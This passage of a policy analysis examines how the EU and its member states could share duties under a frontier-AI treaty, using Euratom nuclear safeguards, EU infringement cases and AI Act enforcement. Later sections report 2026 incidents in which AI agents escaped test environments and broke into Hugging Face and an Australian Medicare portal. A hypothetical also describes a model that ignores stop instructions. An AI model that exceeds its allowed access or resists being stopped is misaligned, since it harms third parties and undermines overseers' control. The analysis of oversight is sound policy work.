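Article 19 of the agreement usefully lets the IAEA's Board report to the UN Security Council without first deciding whether Euratom or the state is at fault. The Board may do this if the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, though it must give whichever of the two is concerned a chance to reassure the Board. The parties cannot take the finding to arbitration.

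An AI treaty could adopt the same rule. Japan would then need to show only that the agency could not account for what the chips in A had done. The rule on responsibility would matter later, when someone had to remedy the breach. The weakness is that a board of governments makes a political decision. Euratom does not vote on it because it is only an observer at the IAEA, and has been since 1975 according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission to the Council* (2006).

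### Duplicate inspections and the 1992 partnership

In practice, the two inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes how IAEA inspectors either watched Euratom inspectors or worked with them in joint teams. Reactor fuel plants took up 60 per cent of the inspection effort. At one uranium fuel plant, the IAEA alone spent 450 person-days a year, which is more than one inspector on site every day. Two plants making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel took about 650 and 400 person-days.

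The IAEA took more than 300 samples for laboratory analysis in 1990, and Euratom probably took at least as many, although half the total would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system.

On 28 April 1992, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European Commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person". Where two inspectors had done or watched the same task, one would now do it, with quality controls so that both organisations could rely on the result. The IAEA and Euratom would also share laboratories, train inspectors together and replace some visits with cameras and automatic instruments.

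Blix told the IAEA's Board that he would not delegate the agency's tasks to Euratom, because the IAEA had to see all the necessary information and reach its own conclusions. Euratom staff could install a sealed camera, for example, but a device on the camera would record its location, and the two organisations would review the footage together in Luxembourg. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* reports that inspectors still review footage there.

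The IAEA's inspection effort in these states fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. The partnership does not explain all of this 60 per cent fall, because two large plants had also shut. Figures for single plants are better evidence of the partnership's effect. Inspection effort fell from 450 person-days to 65 at a German uranium fuel plant, and from about 650 to 330 at one of the mixed-fuel plants, though the latter was not fully operating.

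Thorstensen and Chitumbo worked for the IAEA and described its own programme. They show that inspections became cheaper, but do not measure whether inspectors became more or less likely to notice a diversion. Still, much of the earlier effort was clearly duplication. An AI agency should start by sharing tasks and instruments with the EU's inspectors instead of sending its own to watch them.

### Looking for what nobody declared

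Material accounts can reveal a theft from a declared plant but not the existence of an undeclared one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. The IAEA responded with additional protocols, which give it more information and access. In a June 2026 speech to the IAEA's Board, the EU still called them "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared activities (European External Action Service, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

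Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed their Additional Protocol with the IAEA in September 1998. It could enter into force only when Euratom and all of these states had told the IAEA they were ready, which took until 30 April 2004.

The *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria...* (Centre for International Law, 1998) divides declarations between Euratom and the states by subject. Euratom declares uranium mines and stocks of raw uranium and thorium. The states declare their plans for the next ten years, as well as activities that need not involve nuclear material, such as fuel-cycle research and centrifuge manufacture. Both describe the buildings on each nuclear site.

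The state, however, is always responsible for providing access. It must let the IAEA into any place on a nuclear site, normally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there for another visit. The IAEA may also name any other location in the country and ask to take samples of soil, air or dust there. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA nearby or by other means. The state can ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets and sensitive designs but must still let inspectors do what they need to rule out undeclared work.

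The division can change because Annex III, in Lexaris' *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria...*, lets a state entrust some of its tasks to the Commission. The state informs the other parties in a side letter, and the Commission confirms that it accepts. This is more useful to outsiders than most declarations of competence because they learn who will do a particular job.

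### The separate agreement for France

France has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige it to accept IAEA safeguards. It accepts some voluntarily under a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA that entered into force in September 1981. Most inspectors who visit French plants come from the Commission, according to the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur.

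Euratom's rules do not apply to material or installations that France has assigned to defence. In French plants that handle both civil and military material, the European Commission's 2025 regulation still requires accounts of the civil material but allows exceptions to other duties for national security. France and the Commission agree on the procedures for material that France might later assign to defence.

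The other member states have a smaller exemption. Under the 1973 agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor. It must tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn, but does not have to reveal classified information about the activity.

These exemptions would be dangerous in a treaty meant to cover military computing. If a government could withdraw chips from the register by assigning them to defence, it could use them for a forbidden training run. France's mixed plants are a better model for a data centre that rents chips to companies and an intelligence service. The EU could account for the commercial chips and leave the rest to the state and the international agency.

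### Dividing the work for AI chips

An EU inspectorate, perhaps within the AI Office, could keep records of AI chips as Euratom does of nuclear material. Data centres would report every chip they bought, moved or scrapped, and the inspectorate would pass the changes to the international agency. One EU register would work better than 27 national ones, because companies can move chips freely between member states. The EU would need a new law for this, because the AI Act sets up no such register.

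EU inspectors could also do the first checks at commercial sites. They would compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, read the logs and electricity meters, and repeat a randomly chosen part of a declared training run to see whether it gave the recorded result. The international agency would choose some sites itself and seal its own instruments, so that it did not have to take the EU's findings on trust.

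In the invented case, the accounts would have exposed the company. Its 1,000 chips could provide 840,000 chip-hours in five weeks, but the declared ten-day run needed only 240,000. The other 600,000 would be equivalent to nuclear material unaccounted for. A monthly report would have come too late, because the run passed the limit around the twelfth day. A meter sending daily readings could have shown on the eleventh day that the chips were still in use.

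The company was also foreign and only rented the chips. Euratom requires the local management of an installation under foreign control to fulfil the duties. The AI register could likewise make the data centre responsible for reporting, whoever its customers were.

The draft treaty would probably cover far more sites than nuclear safeguards do. The 1992 partnership covered about 130 nuclear facilities and 128 smaller locations, whereas the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100 chips would include many university clusters. Euratom lets a national authority group very small holders of nuclear material into one account and supervise them, and universities could report in the same way.

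National authorities would have to do the rest. If a data centre's operator refused entry, EU inspectors would need the local police, as the Commission already does when a company resists a competition inspection. Finding unregistered clusters would depend partly on intelligence services, which remain national. Only the state could admit inspectors to a military site, where it could use managed access, for example by covering screens while inspectors counted chips and read a sealed meter.

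A side letter would suit the many governments with few AI specialists. Malta, for example, could use one to entrust the inspection of its commercial sites to the Commission, while France kept its own inspectors. Another treaty party, such as Japan, would know in advance whom to contact in each country.

### Where the comparison fails

Euratom has powers over nuclear material that the EU lacks over chips. Under the Euratom Treaty, it owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use, although companies may hold and consume them. Its inspectors have the right to access places, records and people at any time. If an operator refuses them access, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, which national authorities must enforce. For serious violations, the Commission can take material away from a company or put the company under outside management for up to four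 months.

The founders granted these powers in 1957 because they thought nuclear energy was the key technology of the future and hoped that joint control would bring their countries closer together, according to a paper published by Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy. The nuclear industry was still small then. Governments would give up much more by putting Europe's AI chips under similar control today.

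The EU's lack of a right to enter data centres matters more than its lack of ownership of the chips inside them. The AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and evaluate models, but gives it no right of entry comparable to Euratom's access to nuclear plants. The EU could probably create such a right for commercial data centres under Article 114 of the TFEU without owning the chips.

The physical differences are harder to overcome. Plutonium that leaves a store is missing from the next count, but somebody can copy a trained model and leave the original in place, and the register would still match the chips. Unused computing time also leaves nothing to count afterwards, so an inspector who arrives a month late has to rely on records made at the time.

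Nuclear inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium in dust long after the work has stopped, but the heat and electricity bill from a forbidden training run look much the same as those from a permitted one. A government that diverts plutonium must still build a weapon, which gives the IAEA some time to raise the alarm. A forbidden model is ready to use when the run ends, and its developer could send a copy abroad within hours. For AI, metering and the power to stop a run would therefore matter more than yearly inspections.

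## How the EU makes its member states comply

When an inspector finds a forbidden training run, someone must have the power to stop it. If a national authority let the run happen, someone must also make that authority do its job next time. Most treaties leave this to protests, retaliation or a tribunal. The EU's own court can fine member states, so a treaty partner gets some enforcement without having to organise it. However, the partner does not control that enforcement and may wait years for a result.

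### Suing a member state over a mixed agreement

Article 216(2) TFEU binds the member states to the treaties that the EU concludes, so national authorities must apply such a treaty even when it conflicts with their own statutes. The Court of Justice explained in *Kupferberg* (1982) that member states carrying out such a treaty also fulfil a duty to the EU, which has promised the outside country that the treaty will be kept. Velli (2024) concludes in *The Principle of Sincere Cooperation in EU External Relations Law* that members must comply so that the EU is not found liable abroad.

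Member states make their own commitments in a mixed agreement, and it was once unclear how many of these the Commission could enforce. The first of two important judgments on this question is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2002), Case C-13/00. The agreement on the European Economic Area, which links the EU and its members with countries such as Norway, required every party to join the 1971 version of the Berne Convention on copyright by 1 January 1995, but Ireland missed the deadline.

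The Commission used the infringement procedure, now in Article 258 TFEU. It first sends a letter of formal notice asking the government to explain itself. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion that sets out the breach and a deadline for ending it. It can go to court only after that deadline. Ireland received its letter in April 1998 and replied that it was finishing a copyright bill. It received the reasoned opinion in December and promised a new law by the end of 1999. The Commission sued in January 2000.

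Ireland admitted that it had breached its duty to join the Berne Convention and asked for six more months. The United Kingdom, which intervened on Ireland's side, argued that the Court could rule only on matters that EU law had harmonised. The Court rejected this argument on procedural grounds but still examined whether it had the power to rule. It held that the parts of a mixed agreement within EU competence have the same status as an agreement the EU concludes alone. The Convention covered a field "in large measure" within EU competence, so the Commission could enforce the duty to join it.

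The second judgment, *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2004), Case C-239/03, went further. For decades a hydroelectric plant had poured fresh river water and silt into the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille. The Commission sued France in the European Court of Justice under a mixed agreement on pollution of the Mediterranean. France objected that no EU law dealt with discharges of this kind. The judges found that this did not matter, because EU law covered most of the wider field. They also read the agreement strictly, as a text meant partly to prevent pollution caused by public authorities' failure to act.

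That reasoning would help a partner in a frontier-AI treaty. The AI Act covers much of the regulation of general-purpose models, so the Commission could probably sue member state A for failing to inspect a commercial data centre even if the EU had never passed a training limit of its own.

A badly worded declaration of competence could weaken the Commission's case. In the MOX plant dispute, the Court relied on how the EU had described its powers when it joined the law of the sea convention, and held that the EU had taken on the shared parts of the convention only where EU rules already existed. If an AI declaration left training limits to the member states "until the EU legislates", A could argue that the Commission could not yet enforce the limit.

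The Commission has no such power over military computers, since it can enforce only what lies within EU competence. It sued the United Kingdom for withholding data about dismantling a small naval training reactor in Greenwich, but the Court dismissed the case in 2005 because the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. The Commission could still act if A labelled a commercial cluster as military to keep inspectors out. It can go directly to the Court, which sits in private, under Article 348 TFEU if a member state misuses its right to keep security information secret.

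### Fines

The judgment against Ireland imposed no fine. A first judgment normally only declares the breach, which the state must then end. If the state does not, the Commission can return to the Court under Article 260 TFEU and ask for a lump sum, a penalty that grows until the state complies, or both. The Commission began this second stage against Ireland in 2003, as Gorini reported in *European Commission* (2003). The 1971 text took effect for Ireland in March 2005, ten years late.

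The closest precedent for punishing a missed inspection is a fisheries case against France. In 1991 the Court found that France had not properly checked whether its fishing boats obeyed EU conservation rules. Undersized fish were still on sale in French ports a decade later. In 2005 the Court ordered France to pay 20 million euros at once and almost 58 million for every further six months of lax inspection. The case shows that the Court will punish a state for inspecting badly as well as for passing bad laws, but the penalty came 14 years after the first judgment.

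A determined government can hold out even longer. In 2024 the Court fined Hungary 200 million euros, plus a million a day, for ignoring a 2020 judgment on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds that Hungary was due to receive. No international tribunal can collect a fine this way. But the money goes to the EU's budget, so a treaty partner harmed by a breach gets none of it.

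### Speaking with one voice

The EU can also discipline a member state that tries to do more than the treaty requires. Under the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU and its members must assist each other and must not undermine common positions. The European Court of Justice applied this duty to Sweden's conduct in a treaty body in *Commission v Sweden* (2010), Case C-246/07.

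The EU and all its member states belong to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals. Sweden wanted the parties to ban PFOS, a chemical used in stain repellents and firefighting foam. On 6 July 2005 a Council working group agreed that PFOS had the relevant dangerous properties. But it planned to propose PFOS first under a smaller regional treaty, after the Commission had drafted EU controls, and it postponed choosing substances for the Stockholm Convention. Eight days later Sweden, acting alone, proposed adding PFOS to the Stockholm Convention.

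Sweden argued that the Council had not adopted a position that Sweden could have broken, and that the EU had no rule on PFOS yet. The Commission accepted for the purposes of the case that the EU did not have exclusive competence. The judges still ruled against Sweden. They held that a common position does not need a particular form, and the Council papers showed a shared strategy of not proposing PFOS for the time being, partly because a worldwide ban could lead developing countries to ask for more aid.

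The convention's voting rule worsened the problem. As in the high seas agreement, the EU and its members may not both vote, so an EU vote against the proposal would have prevented Sweden from voting, and a Swedish vote for it would have deprived the EU of its votes.

Denmark and the United Kingdom objected that a duty to cooperate should not take away powers that the founding treaties leave to the members. The Netherlands added that Sweden could not be expected to wait indefinitely. These objections have some force, because the Court treated a postponed decision as a strategy, and a government in Sweden's position could find it hard to tell the two apart. (The parties to the convention restricted PFOS in May 2009, almost a year before the judgment.)

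Governments have less excuse for departing from an EU position once the Council has formally adopted it. At the 2014 rail meeting that led to the COTIF case, Germany voted against the EU's position because it thought the position was unlawful. In 2019 the Court held that Germany should have followed the position until a court ruled otherwise.

Suppose the AI treaty's parties could lower the training limit from 10^24 operations to 10^23, and Sweden wanted to propose this while the Council was still discussing it. Sweden would probably have to wait. Japan would then hear one European position instead of several, which makes negotiating simpler, but it might hear that position late, and the more cautious governments could not move ahead of the others. Because AI changes so fast, this is a real drawback of joint membership. A treaty could reduce it by letting a scientific body propose new thresholds,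 so that no European government had to go first.

### No suing each other elsewhere

Member states also cannot take each other to outside arbitration over the parts of a mixed agreement that have become EU law. Ireland brought such a claim against the United Kingdom in 2001, over the MOX plant, under the law of the sea convention. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), Case C-459/03, the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken the rule, now in Article 344 TFEU, that member states may settle disputes about EU law only by the methods in the founding treaties. Much of the convention had become EU law when the EU joined it, and Ireland had also asked the arbitrators to take EU directives into account.

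The Court added that Ireland should have informed and consulted the EU institutions before starting any such case. The convention itself was not an obstacle, because under Article 282 its own procedures give way to another binding procedure that the parties to a dispute have already agreed on. An AI treaty would need a similar clause.

Germany therefore could not take A to the AI treaty's tribunal over a commercial training run, even though A's neighbours may be the first to notice that its inspectors are not doing their work. Germany could instead ask the Commission to act and, after three months, sue A in the Court of Justice under Article 259 TFEU. Member states have rarely sued each other this way. The rule does not bind treaty parties outside the EU, such as Japan, so only they could take A to the tribunal over such a run.

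### Who enforces the AI Act

Infringement cases target governments, but most of the duties in a frontier-AI treaty would in practice fall on companies. The EU's ability to perform those duties depends on the authorities that supervise the companies.

The AI Act splits enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require providers to correct problems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

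An amending regulation expanded the AI Office's responsibilities. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The office now has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). One example is a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The amendments also extended the office's powers over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

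National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*. Fines for prohibited uses of AI reach 7 per cent of turnover or 35 million euros. But the rules on high-risk systems, which would give these authorities most of their work, do not apply yet. Amendments to the AI Act postponed many of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and others to 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

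Many member states also missed the deadline for naming their authorities. They had to name at least two by 2 August 2025, one to supervise the market and one to approve the bodies that test high-risk systems. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act, counted nine that had named both. Twelve had only a draft law or a single authority, and six had named none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. France, Germany and the Netherlands, which would matter a great deal under an AI treaty, were among the twelve.

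Some of these governments have probably named their authorities since, and postponing the rules made the delay less urgent. The delay is still a poor sign for a treaty under which the same governments would inspect data centres, because naming an authority is much easier than hiring people who can read a training log.

The AI Office has its own shortage. The unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, although that was before it could compel providers to cooperate. (Its first inquiries under the new powers concern the incidents of 2026.)

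Central supervision is nonetheless an advantage for treaty partners. If the AI Office fails to supervise a model developer, the failure is the EU's own, and correcting it does not require an infringement case against a member state. This advantage does not extend to data centres. The office can keep a finished model off the European market, but the AI Act gives it no clear power to have a data centre switched off during a training run. An EU law implementing the treaty would have to add that power.

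### Closed to outsiders, and slow

Japan cannot start an infringement case. It can send the Commission a complaint, as anyone can, but the Court has held since the 1980s that the Commission is free to decide whether to sue. The Commission may be reluctant to sue a government whose cooperation it needs on other matters, such as the next budget. It is also poorly placed to judge the invented case, because its own AI Office accepted the company's plan.

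Cases about missing authorities show how much the European Commission's priorities vary. In May 2024, the Commission sent letters to ten governments that had failed to set up authorities under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing that had begun to apply eight months earlier. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland, which should have named authorities under the EU's deforestation law by 30 December 2023, received their first letters only in November 2026. The EU had postponed that law's main duties in the meantime, which partly explains the wait. Many states have also failed to set up authorities under the AI Act, and the Commission has warned that it may open cases against them too.

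The cases are slow. In the four judgments described here, the court stage took between 16 months and almost three years. The judgment came about four years and seven months after the breach in the MOX plant case, four years and nine months after it in Sweden's, and more than seven years after it in the copyright case. Fines would take longer. If A missed an inspection in January 2030 and the case moved at the speed of Sweden's, the Court would declare the breach in October 2034, long after the five-week training run had ended.

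The Court can act much faster by ordering interim measures under Article 279 TFEU while a case is pending. In July 2017 the Commission asked it to stop Poland from logging in the Białowieża forest, and the Court's vice-president ordered a halt within a week. The Commission then complained that logging had continued, and in November the Court threatened a penalty of at least 100,000 euros a day. But the Commission had sent its first letter more than a year before it sued. Even a week is rather slow for stopping an AI training run, which could finish before a state had answered the Commission's first letter.

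The objection is right about single runs, but it is weaker against lasting failures, such as a government that never sets up an inspectorate or gives it no right of entry. A daily fine suits these failures because they can continue for years. Most governments also comply before the Court rules. On the day of its November 2026 decisions, the Commission closed 55 cases because the states concerned had solved the problem.

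Japan should also compare this with the assurance of compliance it would get from other parties. If an American or Chinese agency failed to inspect a data centre, no outside court could fine its government.

### What treaty partners could ask for

The easiest improvement would be a duty to report. Whenever the Commission opened an infringement case about the treaty, the EU would tell the other parties which member state and which duty it concerned, and update them at each later stage. This would need little extra work because the Commission already keeps a public register of its infringement decisions (European Commission, 2026). The register shows the stage a case has reached but not the Commission's letters to the member state, which usually stay confidential. A treaty could require a short summary of what the state had done wrong and what it had promised to do about it.

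No existing mixed agreement seems to contain such a duty, and governments may dislike having their failures reported to the United States and China. But they would have trouble calling it an intrusion, because the basic facts are already on a public website.

From reports, Japan would learn only about cases the Commission had chosen to open. The treaty should therefore also let any party send the Commission a complaint and receive a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days. The Commission's own target for deciding what to do with a complaint is one year. The Commission would keep its discretion, because it could answer that it would not sue. A clause obliging it to sue would be riskier, because the Court of Justice might see such a clause as outside interference in how the EU enforces its own law.

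Treaty partners have the most leverage before the treaty takes effect. They could insist that Europe's benefits, such as easier access to American chips, begin in each member state only when it has named an inspectorate and given it the power to enter data centres. If the AI Act had carried a similar condition, in June 2026 nine states would have met the requirement to name an inspectorate, and the others would have had a much stronger incentive to act quickly than a letter from the Commission.

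To stop a training run in progress, the EU would need an authority that could act if the national one did not. The European Central Bank can take over the supervision of a small bank from a national authority. An EU law could similarly let the AI Office order a commercial data centre to cut off a customer if the national inspectorate did not respond within a day. The office would need someone on duty to give the order, which a unit of 36 people could hardly manage alongside its present work.

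## One developer, several jurisdictions: where the division fails

The Commission and the Court of Justice can discipline member governments, but the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American. The US government can give those companies orders that no European institution can overrule. A mixed agreement divides duties between the EU and its member states, and that division leaves out the US government. Two episodes in 2026 showed how the three authorities overlap. The first was an American export order in June, and the second was a series of incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers.

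### The export order of 12 June

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. European officials wanted to test it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission could not yet compel Anthropic to grant it, because the AI Office's powers began only in August.

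At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations try out Mythos before its wider release. But the agreement was only in principle. The two sides still had to settle how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

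On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

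According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government cited its national security powers but did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. It complied with the directive but argued that a government should block models only through a transparent statutory process.

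On 30 June Mythos 5 became available again to a small group of approved organisations, and Fable 5 returned to the public a day later. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September. Its access covers defensive use and excludes a newer version, Techzine reports. The order explains only part of that delay, because Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the terms. (OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra model about a week after releasing it.)

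### The incidents disclosed in July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs. On 30 July it reported that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations after a setup error gave the models internet access, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

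A third case came to light later. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

The European Commission acted under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had briefed them before going public. According to The Next Web, Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead member on AI, complained about the Hugging Face case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament.

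OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) lists security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use among the subjects of the office's first requests to leading developers. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

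In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission used its power over unfair and deceptive business practices to subpoena both companies, CBS News reported in October. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down any model costing $100 million or more to train.

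Australia had no dedicated AI regulator, so its government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one recommendation was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and another concerned a possible offence of failing to prevent AI incidents. The government also plans to legislate in 2027 and, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports, to create an AI safety regulator.

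### If the developer's home state stays outside

A treaty binds only its parties. If the United States stayed out of a frontier-AI treaty, the treaty would give Europe no power over a training run in Texas, even if the EU and all 27 member states signed it. A mixed agreement would not solve this problem, and neither would any other form of European participation.

American membership would change much more, because the United States would then owe the other parties a duty to prevent dangerous runs on its territory. The June order showed that it has the means to do so. On the day the order arrived, Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing both models. The European procedures for correcting a national authority are all much slower.

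Membership alone would not have protected ENISA, however. The United States acted on grounds of national security, and governments usually insist on a treaty exception for that. The EU would need a specific clause requiring a party that cuts off a model to keep it available to the other parties' safety testers, or at least to consult them first. Washington might accept this for a few named institutions, but hardly for every foreign user.

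The German Marshall Fund proposes a less ambitious remedy, a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes early. It also notes that export controls on frontier AI need the cooperation of countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are home to essential parts of the chip industry. This gives Europe some bargaining power. Joint participation might help a little in those talks, because the EU controls access to its market while the Dutch government knows ASML and issues its export licences.

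### Training in Texas, customers in Germany

Suppose a Californian company trains a model in Texas and stores its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) there. It runs a copy in an Irish data centre for its European customers. A German customer gives an agent a task, and the agent breaks into a server in Australia. The table shows who could act at each stage, and what a mixed agreement would add if the United States were not a party.

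| Stage | Where | Who could act | What a mixed agreement would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Texas | United States | Nothing |
| Storing the weights | Texas, with a copy in Ireland | United States; Ireland for the copy | A duty to guard the Irish copy, if the treaty covers security |
| Running the model | Ireland | Ireland for the site; AI Office for the developer | Duties for both the EU and Ireland |
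| Sale and use | Germany | AI Office and German authorities | Duties for both the EU and Germany |
| Damage | Australia | Australia | A possible claim against the Europeans |

If the treaty limited only training, Australia would have no claim against anyone in Europe. If it also covered how companies run their models, Australia could complain to the EU and Ireland, and a clause like Article 6 of Annex IX would require them to name whoever was responsible. Joint participation therefore helps with the stages that take place in Europe, as long as the treaty covers them.

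The division also works fairly well when a company moves its operations. If the developer moved its European copy from Dublin to Helsinki, Finland would replace Ireland as the state responsible for the site, and the EU's duties would stay the same. But the company could just as easily move the copy to a country outside the treaty and still serve the same German customer. The EU could then act only through its rules on what companies may sell in Europe.

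### A law about the European market

The AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2(1), reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 2 Scope*).

However, the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and a laboratory that trains a model in America and never offers it to Europeans has not placed it there. Article 2(8), in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before their release. Another paragraph exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the testing exclusion covers the summer's incidents, because both companies were testing their models. Stanciuc reports the opposite view from people familiar with the Commission's plans, who say the incidents could count as a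 failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other model in the Hugging Face incident. Sol was OpenAI's flagship, and the Act's exclusion for testing before release fits badly if Europeans could already use the model. The second model was more powerful and unreleased, so the exclusion fits it well. But the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. The exclusion also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase means planned trials, so an accidental escape does not fit it easily.

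Two other points favour the companies. The Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, and Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes Hugging Face as American. The breaches came before the AI Office had its enforcement powers, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

A frontier-AI treaty could fill this gap by applying its duties to training and testing instead of sale. This would not require joint participation, because the EU could accept such duties for companies with or without its member states.

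Joint participation could make the gap harder to close. If the EU's declaration of competence claimed only what the AI Act covers, testing before release would appear to belong to the member states. But the Act gives the AI Office sole supervision of general-purpose model providers, so most national authorities would have neither the specialists nor the mandate to supervise such testing. If a model under test in Paris got into a Japanese system, Japan might find that France was formally responsible but had nobody assigned to supervise the test. The EU should extend its own law to internal testing before it signs, or at least claim competence over it in its declaration.

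### One model for civil and military users

The United States plans to use Mythos in Gold Eagle, a federal programme that finds and fixes software flaws. Faegre Drinker lists the programme's partners as including AI developers, infrastructure operators and the Department of Defense, through the National Security Agency. ENISA tests the same model for civil purposes. It would be hard for a treaty to classify such a model as either civil or military.

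The AI Act settles part of this for Europe. According to its recitals, a system that a provider sells for both military and civil purposes must meet the Act's requirements for its civil uses. The armed forces' own use is outside the Act.

A mixed agreement helps most when a defence ministry uses a commercial model. The EU could answer for the model itself and France for its defence ministry's use of it, so together they could accept duties covering every user.

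Even so, one set of weights would have two supervisors. If the French armed forces discovered that their version ignored instructions to stop, the commercial version would probably have the same fault, but Article 346 of the TFEU would let France withhold the discovery from the AI Office. The treaty should therefore require each party to warn the civil supervisor of any fault the two versions are likely to share. The warning need not reveal what the armed forces were using the model for.

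### Waiting for someone else to act

When several regulators know about the same problem, each can assume that another is dealing with it. There is no good evidence that this happened in 2026. What went wrong in Australia was simpler. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

- On 19 June the agent entered the portal.
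- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff noticed the email in a daily check.
- Nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

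Eighty-three days passed before the company told anyone in the Australian government, and another nine before the people who could coordinate a response knew. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* treats the case as an early example of a wider problem and examines how agencies share information and escalate incidents.

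A mixed agreement would put Europe at greater risk of such confusion, because a foreign government or a company could report to any of 28 parties. Companies already deal with both the EU and its member states. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in May 2026 and also began contacting member states about it. If a developer reported an escaped agent to the German cybersecurity agency, the AI Office might never hear of it. If the developer told both, each might leave the follow-up to the other.

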